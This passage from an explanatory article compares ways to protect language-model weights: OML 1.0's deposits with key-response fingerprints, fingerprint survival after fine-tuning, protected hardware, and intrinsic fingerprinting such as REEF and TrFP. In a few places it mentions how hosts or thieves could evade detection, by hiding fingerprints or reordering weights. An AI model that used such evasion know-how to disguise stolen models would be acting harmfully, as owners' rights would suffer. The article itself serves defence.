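3. From time to time, a prover sends the host a secret key and passes the reply to the platform.
4. The platform looks for a permission for that key. If there isn't one, and the reply matches the fingerprint, the host loses its deposit.

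The permission also protects honest hosts. A host can show that it reported the query, so it can safely give the fingerprint response. Cheng and colleagues call the result "next-day security" because the platform discovers cheating afterwards rather than preventing it.

The deposit deters a host if the expected loss is larger than the money saved by cheating. If D is the deposit, P the chance of getting caught, s the number of unreported queries and f the fee for each, the condition is

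P × D > s × f

Suppose a host could save $10,000 by avoiding a fee of $0.001 on each of 10 million queries. If the platform is almost certain to catch it, a deposit slightly above $10,000 is enough to deter it. If the host can hide the fingerprints well enough to reduce the chance of being caught to 5%, the deposit has to exceed $200,000. Honest hosts would have to put down the same amount, so unreliable fingerprints make the scheme more expensive for everyone.

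Cheng and colleagues calculate that 1,024 fingerprints would have at most a one in a million chance of missing a host that hides more than 1.4% of its queries. With 8,192 fingerprints, that threshold falls to 0.2%. Both calculations assume that every fingerprint works, that a single match is proof, and that the platform eventually uses all the fingerprints.

The paper's fine-tuning test weakens these figures. The researchers put different numbers of fingerprints into Mistral-7B and trained it for three passes over Alpaca. Afterward, 712 of 1,024 fingerprints survived, but only 1,171 of 8,192 did. With those survivors, the platform could reliably catch a share of hidden queries as small as about 1.9% with the smaller set and 1.2% with the larger, so using eight times as many fingerprints brings only a modest improvement.

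Perinucleus fingerprints would do better, because more than 4,900 of 8,192 survived a similar test in Llama-3.1-8B. They would lower the figure to about 0.3%, or somewhat higher if the platform waited for several matches before taking a deposit.

When the host added a system prompt, only 47% of 1,024 fingerprints worked in the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B. Training with a variety of prompts raised this to 98% without reducing the model's utility score of 0.60. With the same training, the base version reached about 99%, but its utility score fell from 0.55 to 0.46. Stronger safeguards raised the score to 0.50 and left 94% of the fingerprints working.

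In the detailed version of Cheng and colleagues' protocol, the host sends every query to the platform. This conflicts with their claim that hospitals and banks could run models locally without exposing confidential information, and they acknowledge in their own comparison that fingerprinting fails to protect privacy when the owner charges for use. The host could instead send a hash of each query, which would still let the platform check whether the host had reported a key, but the service would depend on the platform being online for every query.

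OML 1.0 does little about outsiders, because a thief who breaks into a host's computers has signed no contract and put down no deposit. If each licensed copy has its own fingerprints, the platform could trace the stolen model to the host that lost it, but a contract would have to specify whether the host is liable for the theft.

Six of the paper's twelve authors list an affiliation with the Sentient Foundation, an organisation that promotes OML. Two of them, Himanshu Tyagi and Pramod Viswanath, also helped write the paper on scalable fingerprinting. This connection explains the emphasis on large numbers of single-use fingerprints and gives them an interest in the method's success. They describe OML 1.0 as "deployable today", but their evidence is laboratory tests on 7-billion-parameter models. Those tests do not show whether hosts would accept the terms or whether a platform could settle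 disputes over deposits.

### Preventing a copy from running

An owner might prefer a copy that doesn't work without permission. The simplest approach is to add a check to the software that runs the model, but anyone who has the files can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to make this harder.

Obfuscation scrambles the software to make the check hard to find. It barely slows the model, but a skilled attacker may still succeed. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that decrypts and runs the model without letting the machine's operator read the weights. It offers much stronger protection, as long as the chip has no serious flaw. Cheng and colleagues write that graphics processors with this feature are not commercially available, although Nvidia had described it for its H100 chips in August 2023.

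Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a computer run a model on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this typically takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation. So a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take about three hours to twelve days.

Protected hardware could have prevented the miqu leak, because the customer's employee would have had no readable file to post. It would also make a stolen file useless to thieves who broke into a hosting company, unless they got the keys too. Fingerprints would then be a second line of defence. An owner who wants people to download and modify a model freely cannot lock up its weights, so detection is the only option of the two.

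### Recognising a model that nobody marked

Owners have released many models without embedded fingerprints, and thieves can take a model before its owner adds one. Intrinsic fingerprints are useful in both cases. The most detailed ones require the suspect model's weights, so they suit cases like miqu, where the weights are public, or disputes in which a court orders the host to hand them over.

REEF and several similar methods run the same texts through two models and record each model's internal signals for each text as a list of numbers. For each model, they compute how similar the lists are for every pair of texts. They then compare the two tables of similarities with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the models are related.

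This measure can badly mislead. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random numbers with n = 200 and d = 8,192 and got a score of 0.976. Long random lists are almost perpendicular to one another, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal, where each text is compared with itself, and comparatively small ones elsewhere. This makes the tables look alike. For random lists, the score should be about d/(d + n), which is also 0.976 here. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal gave 0.001.

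Tang and colleagues compared seven models that were not derived from one another. Even with the corrected formula, the scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, and REEF treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that models become more alike as they learn from similar text.

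In another test, a small Qwen3 model scored 0.685 with a larger model from the older Qwen2.5 family but only 0.674 with its own instruction-following version. The Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models are not a perfect example of unrelated models, since Alibaba made both families and may have trained them on some of the same data. But an owner who relied on the score alone could accuse the wrong developer.

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how the signals change from layer to layer. It records how strongly each layer changes the signal, how that change compares with the neighbouring layer's, and how far the signal has moved from its starting point. Reordering the units inside the model, an easy way to disguise stolen weights, does not affect these measurements. The fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 MiB.

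In tests of TrFP, researchers plotted 56 models from seven families, including versions changed by fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation. Models from different families generally followed separate paths, while modified versions stayed close to the originals. The researchers report that TrFP also withstood pruning and attacks designed to defeat it.

Even a reliable test of descent can mislead when the two models share an ancestor. Mistral had built the leaked model from Meta's Llama 2, so a close match between miqu and Llama 2 would not have shown that miqu came from Mistral. The owner would have to show that the suspect model is closer to the owner's model than to the shared ancestor. The same problem would arise with Llama3-V and MiniCPM, which were both built on Llama 3. The ability to read bamboo characters was more useful evidence in that case because it came from MiniCPM's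 own training.

Distillation creates a similar ambiguity when a developer starts with one company's weights and trains them on another company's answers. TrFP examines what the layers do, so it should mainly reveal the source of the weights. To detect the use of its answers, the second company would need a mark that carries over to models trained on them.

An owner with only API access has fewer methods to choose from. LLMmap compares replies, which a system prompt or random sampling can change. Yang and colleagues therefore use the model's token probabilities instead of its text. Some services report these probabilities, but if a service returns only text, the owner has to estimate them by sending the same question repeatedly. Estimating a probability of 10% to within two percentage points takes about 860 queries, and the repetition could reveal the test.

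None of these methods can tell identical copies apart. The owner could still use such a method to establish that a suspicious service runs the model, and then test for each recipient's embedded fingerprints to try to identify whose copy it is.

### Which method answers which question?

| What the owner wants to know | Suitable method | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this service run the published model or a version of it? | The same key-response fingerprints in every copy | API access and marking before release | The host may have disabled the fingerprints |
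| Whose copy leaked? | Different fingerprints in each copy | API access and a record of who received which set | Coalitions need many more fingerprints |
| Does this file come from a model that nobody marked? | TrFP | The weights of both models | A shared ancestor can also cause a match |
| Which known model does this service resemble? | LLMmap | API access | System prompts and sampling can alter the replies |
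| Did someone train a model on the owner's answers? | PROSE or a text watermark | API access and marking before anyone collects the answers | A copy of the weights can also cause a match |
| Does a licensed host report all its use? | OML 1.0 | A deposit, an auditing platform and unused fingerprints | It does not bind a thief who never signed a licence |
| Is somebody using a stolen copy in private? | None of these methods without access to the copy | Security logs, a witness or a court order | The owner may never learn of the theft |
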